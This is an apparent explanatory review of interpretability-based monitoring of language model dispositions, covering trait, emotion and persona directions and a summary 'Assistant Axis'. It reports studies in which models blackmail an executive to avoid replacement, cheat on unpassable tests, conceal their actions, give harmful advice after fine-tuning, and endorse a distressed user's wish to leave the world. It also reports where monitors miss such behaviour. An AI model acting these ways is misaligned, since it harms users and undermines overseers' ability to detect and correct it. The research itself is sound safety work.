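# Many trait directions or one summary axis for monitoring a language model's dispositions

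## Activations, directions and readings

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To make each prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can inspect these numbers and have begun to use them to monitor a model's dispositions, such as a tendency to flatter or deceive its users. Some monitors reduce the activations to one number that summarises the model's general character. Others produce many numbers, each labelled with a trait such as honesty, sycophancy or desperation. Both kinds use the same few operations on vectors.

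A disposition here is a tendency that shows across many different inputs, so one flattering answer does not make a model sycophantic. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use the word propensity in a similar sense. They distinguish it from capability because more capability only helps with a task, whereas a model can be too averse to risk or not averse enough. The dispositions a model reports in a questionnaire may not carry over to its behaviour (*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, 2026). *EigenBench* (2025) tested five models under five persona instructions and attributed 79% of the variance in their value-alignment scores to the instruction and 21% to the model. Some differences between models therefore persist across prompts, but a monitor has to detect them despite the larger effect of instructions.

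### From activations to concepts

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, gives the arithmetic in one line:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + block_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

Here h_0 is the list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer. Each layer computes a correction from the current list and adds it to the list. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and its length is the same at every layer. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in the list. An activation is the list at one layer for one token, treated as a vector. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 2,600 activations in that model, or about six million numbers, so anyone building a monitor must first choose which layer and tokens to look at.

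Researchers connect such numbers to concepts through the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its appeal to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if the same difference represented gender in both pairs. An activation can lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a network with the Matterhorn as input, whose activation would extend along directions for tallness, symmetry and peak.

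The strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form holds only that some features are directions, and it is nearly impossible to refute because a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. The result can also depend heavily on how the feature is worded. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished white pieces from black with only 62–75% accuracy, but "mine" from "yours" with 99%. Whether a model has a direction for honesty is likewise an empirical question, and the answer may depend on which meaning of "honesty" is tested.

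### Building a trait direction

The usual way to place such a bet is to take a difference of means. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did this for seven traits. For harmlessness they wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's text) telling the model to be safe and responsible, and five telling it that it had no safety constraints. They paired every prompt with the same 30 questions and recorded the activation at the last input token, at one chosen layer. This gave 150 activations that express the trait and 150 that oppose it. They then subtracted one mean from the other and divided the result by its own length:

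d = (m⁺ − m⁻) / ‖m⁺ − m⁻‖

Because both sides use the same questions, whatever is peculiar to a question largely cancels.

Other versions record the activation later. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a recipe for persona vectors in which the model writes full responses under the contrasting prompts and researchers average the activations over the response tokens. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) adds a filter. A second model rates each response for altruism from 0 to 100, and a pair counts only if the response meant to be altruistic scores at least 50 and its opposite scores below 50. The filter helps because prompting for a trait does not always produce it, and the resulting direction may then encode the instruction more than the behaviour. This risk is greater for directions taken from the last input token, before the model has written anything.

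Suppose activations had only two entries. A model produces (4, 5) and (6, 7) under two honest prompts, with mean (5, 6), and (1, 3) and (3, 1) under two dishonest prompts, with mean (2, 2). The difference of the means is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing the difference by its length gives the honesty direction, (0.6, 0.8).

A reading is the dot product of an activation with a direction, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For a new activation (4, 2), the honesty reading is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0. This number is hard to interpret on its own, but the honest mean has a reading of 7.8 and the dishonest mean has a reading of 2.8, so 4.0 is closer to the dishonest side. Changes in activation have readings too. If the activation moves from (4, 2) to (3, 1), the change is (−1, −1) and its reading is −1.4, which equals the new reading minus the old one.

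The activation (0, 5) also has a reading of 4.0, the same as (4, 2), because moving at right angles to a direction does not change the reading. A second direction, such as (1, 0), would distinguish the two activations, since their readings on it are 0 and 4. A single reading does not reflect changes along one dimension in this two-dimensional example, or along 2,303 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B.

### Reading a model and pushing it

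So far the direction has served as a probe, used to read the activation. Researchers can also use it as a steering vector, by adding a multiple of it to the activation while the model is running and checking whether the behaviour changes. Adding 5 times (0.6, 0.8) to (4, 2) gives (7, 6) and raises the honesty reading from 4.0 to 9.0. The arithmetic guarantees this rise, so it takes an experiment to find out whether the model's answers also become more honest.

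Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the direction that detects a concept best is not the one that steers it best. The difference of means ignores how widely activations scatter within each group, whereas a good detector gives less weight to noisy dimensions. In the example above, suppose the two entries vary independently within each group, with standard deviations of 3 in the first and 1 in the second. Along (0.6, 0.8), the two means are about 2.5 standard deviations apart. Along (0.08, 1.00), which nearly discards the noisy first entry, they are about 4.1 apart. The second direction is the better probe, but it no longer points along the difference between the group means.

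Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous family of directions between these two extremes for truthfulness and for sentiment, in three open models. They compared steering strengths at an equal side effect on unrelated text, so that a direction couldn't score higher just by disturbing the model more. The best probe ranked a random example with the concept above a random example without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. Steering worked best nearer the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

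Billa reports a starker case from Gemma-2-2B, where a trained classifier exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer but steering at early layers had no effect. Billa's explanation is that steering with a difference of means works where the concept already lines up with the model's output step, which turns the last activation into a choice of next token. Lee and colleagues argue more generally that it takes an intervention to show that a model uses the information in an activation, because a probe can show only that the information is present.

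Conversely, a vector that steers well may read poorly, as the difference of means did. One direction may do both jobs. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a "toxic persona" direction in OpenAI's GPT-4o that raised or suppressed harmful behaviour when they steered with it and also separated harmful models from harmless ones, but they tested these two uses separately. Monitoring depends on reading, and on Sadeghi and Becker's evidence the standard recipe for trait directions makes reading somewhat less accurate.

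### Two places to take a reading

A monitor can track a model during a conversation or during training. In a conversation, the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed while the text changes. Lambert describes readings at the last token of the prompt that predict how strongly the reply will express a trait. Taking such readings at each turn shows drift over the conversation.

During training, the text stays the same and the model changes. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and the monitor runs the same text through each. Nghiem and colleagues did so every 10 training steps with 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations, and subtracted the readings of the original model. Because the prompts are identical at every checkpoint, they cannot explain a change in the readings. In a conversation, by contrast, a discussion of fraud may well change a dishonesty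 reading even though the model is behaving properly. Training monitors have a different weakness. Nghiem and colleagues take their directions from the model before training, so they have to assume that the directions still mean the same thing afterwards.

### Emergent misalignment and the measures of error

Much of the work on checkpoints aims at emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one subject makes a model misbehave on others. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on nothing but insecure computer code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, in some cases telling users to electrocute themselves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that is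 caused by fine-tuning, occurs on prompts outside the training domain, has content outside that domain, and is not explained by loss of capability. A model trained on bad medical advice that then gives more bad medical advice does not meet this definition, because its answers stay within the training domain.

Wang and colleagues produced the effect by training a model on incorrect car maintenance advice. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They also produced the effect by rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports harmlessness scores that range from 73 to 99 across questions, so any overall rate depends on which questions are asked. Nghiem and colleagues use another model to grade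 the answers, and call a checkpoint dangerous when more than 6% of usable answers score below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

Once the cases are labeled, we can count a monitor's errors. Suppose three dangerous checkpoints score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four safe ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A monitor that raises an alarm above 0.5 misses one of the three dangerous cases, a false negative rate of 33%, and flags one of the four safe ones, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm but still misses the same dangerous case, while lowering it to 0.35 catches every dangerous case but keeps the false alarm. The AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that a random dangerous case scores above a random safe one. In this example, 11 of the 12 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92, compared with 0.5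 for chance.

The best seven-trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). Even a 2.0% false alarm rate would produce 200 false alarms in 10,000 harmless conversations.

Models with the same summary score can behave differently. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical overall rates of misalignment on a standard set of eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one of eight specific behaviours, such as deception or discrimination, differed by more than 0.20 on a scale where 1 is the worst attainable score. A summary reading of activations can also miss differences. Nghiem and colleagues show two training runs of the same model with almost the same reading on one dominant axis, but one run gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The two runs' seven trait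 readings did differ. However, at least one of seven readings will differ somewhat between any two models, and directions with different names may overlap, so one change can appear in several readings. The open question is when many labelled readings show a change that one summary reading hides, and when they only seem to.

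## Sets of labelled trait and emotion directions

More labelled readings help only if each one tracks what its label names. A good test case is a set of 171 emotion directions in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built the set to find out why the model's replies sometimes seem emotional, and ran many tests on it.

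### Building 171 emotion vectors

The list of emotion words runs from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice or a neighbour who wants to install a fence. That made 1,200 stories per emotion, or about 205,000 in total. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through action, dialogue and body language. Without that rule, the direction for "calm" might have mostly detected the word itself.

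The researchers recorded the model's activations on every story, starting at the 50th token because the opening words may not yet reveal the emotion. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Averaging over all the stories for emotion e gives a mean activation m_e, and subtracting the average across emotions gives a first version of the vector:

u_e = m_e − (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_171) / 171

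The honesty direction in the earlier example contrasts honesty with dishonesty, whereas each vector here contrasts one emotion with the average of the whole list. This cancels out whatever all the stories share, such as being short fiction about someone with strong feelings. It also makes every vector depend on the list. Adding fifty more words for anger would shift the average towards anger and change even the vector for "calm". The 171 vectors also add up to zero, so before any rescaling their readings do too, which means the set cannot show all emotions rising together.

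Sofroniew and colleagues found that features of the text unrelated to emotion could still move the readings. They therefore had a model write dialogues with no emotional content at all, in which a user asks for facts, code or practical instructions and an AI supplies them without even a pleasantry. On this neutral text they computed the principal components of the activations, which are the mutually orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most. They kept enough components to explain 50% of the variance and removed those from the emotion vectors. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, write the step as a formula, where each p_k is a neutral component of length 1:

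v_e = u_e − Σ_k (u_e · p_k) p_k

If an emotion vector is (3, 4) and neutral text varies mainly along (1, 0), for example, the step leaves (0, 4).

This projection removes confounds that also vary in neutral text, which probably include subject matter, format and the difference between code and prose. Afterwards the readings fluctuated less from token to token, although the main findings held without the step. The projection can't remove a confound that comes with the emotion itself. The published sample of "desperate" stories includes a man whose rent cheque has bounced and another who faces arrest if he contacts someone again. Neutral dialogues contain no such situations, so the projection would leave in a component for "has run out of options".

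Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, uses this to object to the whole set. Peiris argues that the model may represent situations, such as an agent whose options are narrowing, and that the emotion vectors pick these up because people describe situations in emotional language. A "desperate" reading that tracks hopeless situations could still be useful for monitoring if those situations lead to bad behaviour. The objection is stronger for dangerous situations that people do not usually describe in emotional terms.

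### Testing the labels

Sofroniew and colleagues next tried the vectors on text unlike the stories. They wrote 12 user messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog has died after fourteen years. Readings at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply, were generally high for the matching emotion. The reading for "loving" also rose on all 12 messages, plausibly because the model was about to answer with sympathy.

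A vector could pass this test by responding to vocabulary, so another test changed only a number. A user says they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The higher dose is life-threatening. Early layers showed no systematic difference between the two versions. In later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for the larger dose, and the difference was greatest at the colon before the reply. The user sounds delighted in both versions, so the reading followed the danger rather than the user's mood. This rules out a simple response to words, but Peiris's account explains the result as well as the emotional account does.

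The researchers also compared readings with the model's preferences. They offered it every possible pair of 64 activities, in both orders, and turned its 4,032 choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Across the activities, the correlation between reading and score was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". The researchers also steered with each vector on the tokens describing half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that was evenly matched with another would be chosen about 77% of the time after the first shift and 15% after the second.

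They repeated the steering with 35 vectors. Vectors whose readings correlated more strongly with preference also changed preference more when used for steering (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's choices, but weaker evidence for 35 separate labels, because the correlation could be high even if the vectors differed only in how positive or negative they were.

Steering in a blackmail test distinguishes the labels more clearly. The model plays an AI agent that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. Without steering, the earlier version blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Steering it modestly towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering it equally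 strongly towards "calm" lowered the rate to 0%. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so a scale from positive to negative emotion cannot explain the results.

Steering with the "angry" direction had a less regular effect. Blackmail peaked under weak steering and then declined, partly because a strongly steered model revealed the affair to the entire company, which was arguably worse but didn't count as blackmail because it left the model nothing to threaten with.

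A related experiment used seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. In the example transcript that Sofroniew and colleagues give for steering towards "desperate", the model cheats without any sign of desperation in its text, so a monitor that looked only for emotional language would have missed the cheating.

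### Local emotions and lasting states

The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's feeling differed from the one expected in the reply. Readings at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (r = 0.11) with readings at the colon that follows. The colon readings predicted readings during the reply better (r = 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

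The researchers also found nearly orthogonal directions for the emotions of the person speaking and the other person in the conversation. These directions worked the same way when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with two arbitrary characters. A high "desperate" reading on a user's plea for help is therefore poor evidence about the assistant, and a monitor of the assistant has to record which speaker's turn each reading comes from.

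A disposition should last longer than a sentence, so the researchers looked for a direction that would represent a speaker's emotion even when the conversation was about something else. They generated dialogues that first describe a character's emotional state, then have the character express it, hide it or talk about something unrelated. They trained a classifier on these dialogues to choose among 15 emotions, where chance accuracy is 6.7%. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy was 71% for openly expressed emotions, 76% for hidden ones and 39% when the character discussed a neutral topic.

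The classifier did much worse on ordinary documents. The passages with the highest readings contained little recognisable emotion, and the readings were very low overall. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of its training dialogues. The held-out dialogues came from the same source and would share those quirks, so the classifier's 76% accuracy on them does not establish what it measured. Sofroniew and colleagues do not rule out a lasting emotional state, which the model might store in a form that a single direction cannot read.

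### What post-training changed

Averaging readings over many prompts shows a lasting tendency better. Sofroniew and colleagues did this to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, which had learned to continue text but had not yet been post-trained to act as an assistant. They used the same 171 vectors for both versions, assuming that the vectors kept their meaning. Each reading was the cosine similarity between a vector and the activation at the colon before the reply.

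The emotion profiles of the two versions had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally challenging prompts. The changes between versions were much the same on both kinds of prompt, with a correlation of 0.90. The table gives readings averaged over all prompts for eight of the emotions.

| Emotion | Base model | After post-training | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gloomy | 0.0023 | 0.0329 | +0.0307 |
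| Sad | −0.0019 | 0.0246 | +0.0264 |
| Serene | 0.0186 | 0.0409 | +0.0223 |
| Peaceful | 0.0142 | 0.0325 | +0.0183 |
| Joyful | 0.0146 | −0.0057 | −0.0203 |
| Vindictive | −0.0108 | −0.0338 | −0.0230 |
| Playful | −0.0024 | −0.0304 | −0.0279 |
| Spiteful | −0.0055 | −0.0359 | −0.0304 |

A single positive-to-negative axis would not have shown most of these changes. Of the eight emotions, the four positive ones changed by −0.002 on average and the four negative ones by +0.001. The difference was larger between quiet emotions, which rose by 0.024 on average, and expressive ones, which fell by 0.025.

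These eight rows show the pattern at its clearest, so the emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues had chosen for their 12 test messages provide a fairer check. Excluding "surprised", which is neither clearly positive nor clearly negative, the five positive emotions changed by −0.001 on average and the six negative ones by +0.007. The difference between the two groups moved by about 0.008 in the negative direction, less than a third of the change in "sad" alone. This agrees with the researchers' description of a shift towards less positive and less intense emotions. Someone who saw only this difference would have concluded that post-training made the model slightly gloomier, without learning that it also made spite and vindictiveness less prominent.

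A second reading, for intensity, would recover much of what the first one misses, so monitoring may not need all 171 readings. The correlation of 0.90 also suggests that post-training moved the activations by a similar amount in a similar direction whatever the prompt. If so, the 171 changes largely reflect the same shift, and counting them as 171 separate findings would overstate the evidence.

The intensity axis is also harder to reproduce. Van der Ben and colleagues built emotion vectors for two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using nine stories per emotion. The main axis of these vectors correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, at up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to the 0.81 for Claude. The correlation with human ratings of intensity depended on which model wrote the stories. It reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories and 0.21 with Apertus's,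 compared with 0.66 for Claude. Gemma's stories gave better results in both models, so the difference probably comes from the stories.

The best layer also varied between models. The pleasantness axis was strong in Gemma's early layers and then faded, but in Apertus it appeared only in the second half of the network. A rule such as "read the layer two-thirds of the way through" may therefore fail on another model.

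### Emotion readings in a system card

Developers have begun to publish such readings in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes emotion readings in its welfare assessment. Anthropic does not treat these readings as evidence for or against subjective experience, and it repeats the warning that they follow the local context and apply to any character in the text.

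One test used 450 questions about the model's own circumstances, such as how it feels about a conversation ending. Anthropic subtracted the readings on plain factual questions and combined the emotions into six groups, including sadness, joy and fear. In most of its models, the questions about circumstances produced readings similar to those for messages from distressed users. In Mythos Preview, they produced sadness readings 0.043 lower than the users' messages did, and joy readings 0.028 higher. Wording the questions more positively had a much smaller effect, lowering sadness from 0.014 to 0.007.

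Anthropic also asked another language model to judge how much emotion the replies expressed. These scores correlated only modestly with the readings, from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for positive versus negative emotion. The disagreements were concentrated in replies that describe an emotion without expressing it. In one, the model mentions something like resistance and denies that it is exactly distress. The judge gave the reply 1.2 out of 10 for expressed emotion, while the depression readings were two standard deviations above average. Discussing an emotion may be enough to raise the reading, which would explain the gap more simply than internal states that the model's text does not show. If so, a monitor that treated such replies as concealed distress would raise false alarms.

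Anthropic then compared emotion readings with preferences among 3,600 tasks in four models. Preference correlated with emotional intensity in all four (0.35 to 0.43), but its correlation with positive emotion ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. In Claude Opus 4.6, "enraged" was among the three emotions most strongly associated with preferred tasks. Anthropic interprets this as heightened engagement, since many of the preferred tasks are hard problems or involve people in difficulty.

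The choice of tasks may explain much of the difference between this result and the "blissful" and "hostile" results in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The earlier list of 64 tasks included cyberattacks and fraud, which the model strongly disfavoured and which also had high "hostile" readings. Most of the 3,600 tasks came from everyday use, which has less of this variation. A positive-to-negative reading could therefore predict preference well on the earlier list and poorly on the larger one.

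Peiris examines the same system card's findings on misbehaviour, in which "desperate" readings rose while the model was failing at a task and dropped once it found a way to cheat. In separate experiments, steering with positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering with negative ones reduced them. An alarm triggered by negative emotions would therefore tend to go off when destructive actions were less likely.

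Peiris is most concerned about two episodes in which the model hid what it had done. The system card gives no emotion readings for these episodes. It relies partly on features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many components without a preset list of labels. Features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active. Peiris proposes taking emotion readings on the same episodes. If those readings stayed flat, the set of 171 would have missed the behaviour that is most important for a safety monitor to catch.

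### Persona vectors and the 53-trait audit

Traits can also be chosen to target conduct directly. Unlike emotion vectors, which come from stories about other people, persona vectors come from the model's own responses under opposing instructions. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the persona-vector method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits cover clinicians' conduct, general personality and style, primary-school teaching, and work as an autonomous agent.

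For every trait, a judge model scored responses from 0 to 100, first without steering and then with increasing amounts of it. Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if its score without steering is at least 70 and the strongest steering adds no more than 10 points. A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points with steering. An intractable trait either starts below 70 and its score barely changes, or it cannot be extracted because the model will not produce examples of it.

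| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out "evil" because the model refused to write examples of it. All nine agent traits, including "resourceful" and "ethical", were natural in both models. A psychologist who did not know the results marked seven of the 17 clinician traits as desirable, including all six that were natural in both models. The psychologist considered the seventh, an exploratory stance, desirable only in moderation. Post-training thus appears to have made the desirable traits defaults while leaving the models able to show many undesirable ones when steered.

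Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are rough. A trait that scores 95 without steering can gain at most 5 points, so it counts as natural however good or bad its direction is. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under study. Zeng and colleagues compared it with another judge on three traits and found similar curves, but they used a third model's responses, so the comparison does not show whether gpt-oss-20b scores its own responses fairly.

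The audit tests steering but not the accuracy of readings, which is the bigger gap for monitoring. It also steers only towards each trait. A developer would want to know if an agent became less ethical during training, but the audit doesn't test whether readings along the "ethical" direction would show that.

The standard recipe can also fail to find a direction for a trait that the model can express. It produced no "evil" direction for gpt-oss-20b, but Zeng and colleagues brought out the behaviour by steering the model with a vector from a fine-tuned variant, although some refusals still appeared in its written reasoning. Safety training is most likely to block the recipe for the traits that a safety monitor is meant to watch, so a missing direction is not evidence that the model lacks the trait.

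### Persona vectors through pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested how well trait directions persist through training. They studied evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 of the published pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model.

A base model does not reliably follow instructions to adopt a trait, so they described a character named Alex who has the trait and asked what Alex would do. A judge filtered the continuations for the trait, as with the altruism vectors described earlier, and also for coherence. The filter matters most at early checkpoints, where much of the output is incoherent.

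Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, since the method for finding them cannot work until the model writes coherent text. Steering towards evil reached its full effect early, after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the finished assistant. Their effect on evil and sycophancy fell mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage of post-training that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The same direction can therefore remain usable while its effect on behaviour shrinks, and an alarm threshold set before that stage may no longer suit the model after it.

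Successful steering is weak evidence that a direction has stayed the same, since the earliest vectors still worked despite having a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. A cosine that low is poor for readings. A reading on the early direction equals 0.3 times the reading on the final direction plus about 0.95 times the reading on some direction orthogonal to it, so it mostly measures something else. Neighbouring checkpoints had much more similar vectors, and the vectors moved less as pretraining went on. Reusing directions during a short fine-tuning run, as Nghiem and colleagues did, is therefore more reasonable than reusing them across all of a model's training.

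## From many directions to one summary axis

The 171 emotion readings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed largely together after post-training, and when readings move together, a few numbers can replace many of them. Researchers usually find these numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which also supplied the neutral components for cleaning the emotion vectors. The first component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and it can serve as a summary axis. Researchers can also build a summary axis by taking the vector for the model's default character and subtracting the average vector for many characters it can play.

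### Principal components in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two entries, and a model's average activation is (22, 17) when it plays a reviewer, (14, 23) when it plays a tutor, (2, 7) when it plays a ghost and (10, 1) when it plays a bard. The mean of the four is (12, 12). Subtracting it from each leaves (10, 5), (2, 11), (−10, −5) and (−2, −11).

Each of these vectors has a squared length of 125, so the total variance is 125. Along the direction (1, 0), the readings are 10, 2, −10 and −2, and their average square is 52, or 42% of the total. Along (0.6, 0.8), the readings are 10, 10, −10 and −10, and their average square is 100, or 80% of the total. No direction captures more, so (0.6, 0.8) is the first principal component. The second must be at right angles to the first. In two dimensions that leaves only (0.8, −0.6), which accounts for the remaining 20%.

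Real activations have thousands of entries, so software finds the components from the covariance matrix C, which holds the average product of every pair of entries. Here its rows are (52, 36) and (36, 73). A principal component is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the stretch factor is the variance along it:

C (0.6, 0.8) = (60, 80) = 100 × (0.6, 0.8)

C (0.8, −0.6) = (20, −15) = 25 × (0.8, −0.6)

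The calculation does not use the characters' names. People interpret the first component afterwards, by noticing that the reviewer and the tutor are at one end and the ghost and the bard at the other. The component's sign is arbitrary, since (−0.6, −0.8) captures the same variance as (0.6, 0.8). The reviewer and the tutor both score 10 on the first component, so telling them apart requires the second.

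The other kind of summary axis needs one more measurement, the model's activation when nobody asks it to play a character. If that default activation is (24, 17), subtracting the characters' mean gives (12, 5), and dividing by the length gives the direction (0.92, 0.38). This direction has a cosine of 0.86 with the first component. The two methods agree here only because the default character lies towards one end of the main variation among the other characters. If the default activation were (20, 6), the direction would be (0.8, −0.6), and the first component would carry no information about how far the model had moved from its default.

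### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built both kinds of axis for three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another language model to help create 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each. They paired every prompt with the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 responses per role. A judge model then sorted the responses by whether the tested model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all.

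For each role with enough usable responses, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens. They averaged full and partial role-playing separately, so one role could yield two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 vectors in total. They also collected 1,200 default responses to the same questions, using either no system prompt or one that told the model to be itself.

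PCA on the role vectors needed 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These are small numbers compared with several hundred vectors, but a reading along a single axis still leaves out much of what distinguishes one character from another, especially in Llama. The components explained even less of the variance in ordinary use, between 19.4% and 33.6% on 18,777 replies to prompts from a public collection of chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies.

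The first component had much the same meaning in all three models. Each model has its own coordinates, so the researchers could not compare the components directly. Instead, they compared loadings, which are the cosines between a component and each role vector. The loadings on the first component had a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. Characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan were at one end, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant were at the other.

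Later components were less similar across the models. The second ran from collective beings (swarm, hive) to individuals (teenager, procrastinator) in both Qwen and Llama, and the correlation between their versions was 0.89. In Gemma it ran from informal to systematic roles, and its correlation with the other two was below 0.61. For the third component, the correlation between Qwen's and Llama's versions was only 0.56, and Gemma's had almost nothing in common with either.

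Lu and colleagues then located the default assistant among the roles, scaling each component so that the most extreme roles were at 0 and 1. The default was 0.03 from one end of the first component, and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine. The roles therefore differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant, which justified defining an axis by that resemblance. Their Assistant Axis is the mean default activation minus the mean of the role vectors from full role-playing.

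At the middle layer of each model, the cosine between this axis and the first component was above 0.71. Two random directions in Gemma's 4,608 dimensions would typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.015, so the agreement is far beyond chance. The agreement is still loose, because a cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

Steering with either direction had similar effects on behaviour, and both showed drift in the same kinds of conversation. But the first component did not work for Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of one of the three models, because the default assistant was not at either end of it. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the contrast.

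To check that the result did not depend on using roles, they repeated the procedure with 240 traits, such as dramatic and acerbic. They built the trait directions as described for persona vectors, from responses under opposing instructions. Four components explained 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, while Llama needed seven. The first component ran from traits like conscientious, methodical and calm to traits like flippant, mercurial and bitter. So the main difference among a large set of traits also seems to be how much they resemble the assistant, and a single reading may capture much of the information in 240 trait readings. The later trait components were also more similar across models than the later role components, with cross-model correlations of at least 0.70 for each of the first three trait components.

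The traits also suggest what the Assistant Axis contains. In Qwen, those closest to its assistant end included transparent, grounded and flexible, and those furthest from it included enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. These traits mix conduct and style. Subversive behavior might be a safety problem, but an assistant may be dramatic only because it is writing a play.

Some of this structure seems to predate assistant training. When Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma on the same responses, its first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the finished assistant. But the finished assistant had generated those responses, so the characters were already distinct in the text the base model processed. The comparison shows that the base model can represent the differences between characters, but not whether it would produce them.

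### What the axis detects

Lu and colleagues used the axis to follow simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Three other language models played the user, in 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The readings stayed near the assistant end in coding conversations and mostly did in writing ones. They fell in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, for all three models and all three simulated users. In one therapy-like conversation, Llama's reading declined slowly as a distressed user grew attached to it, and Llama ended by endorsing the user's wish to leave the world behind.

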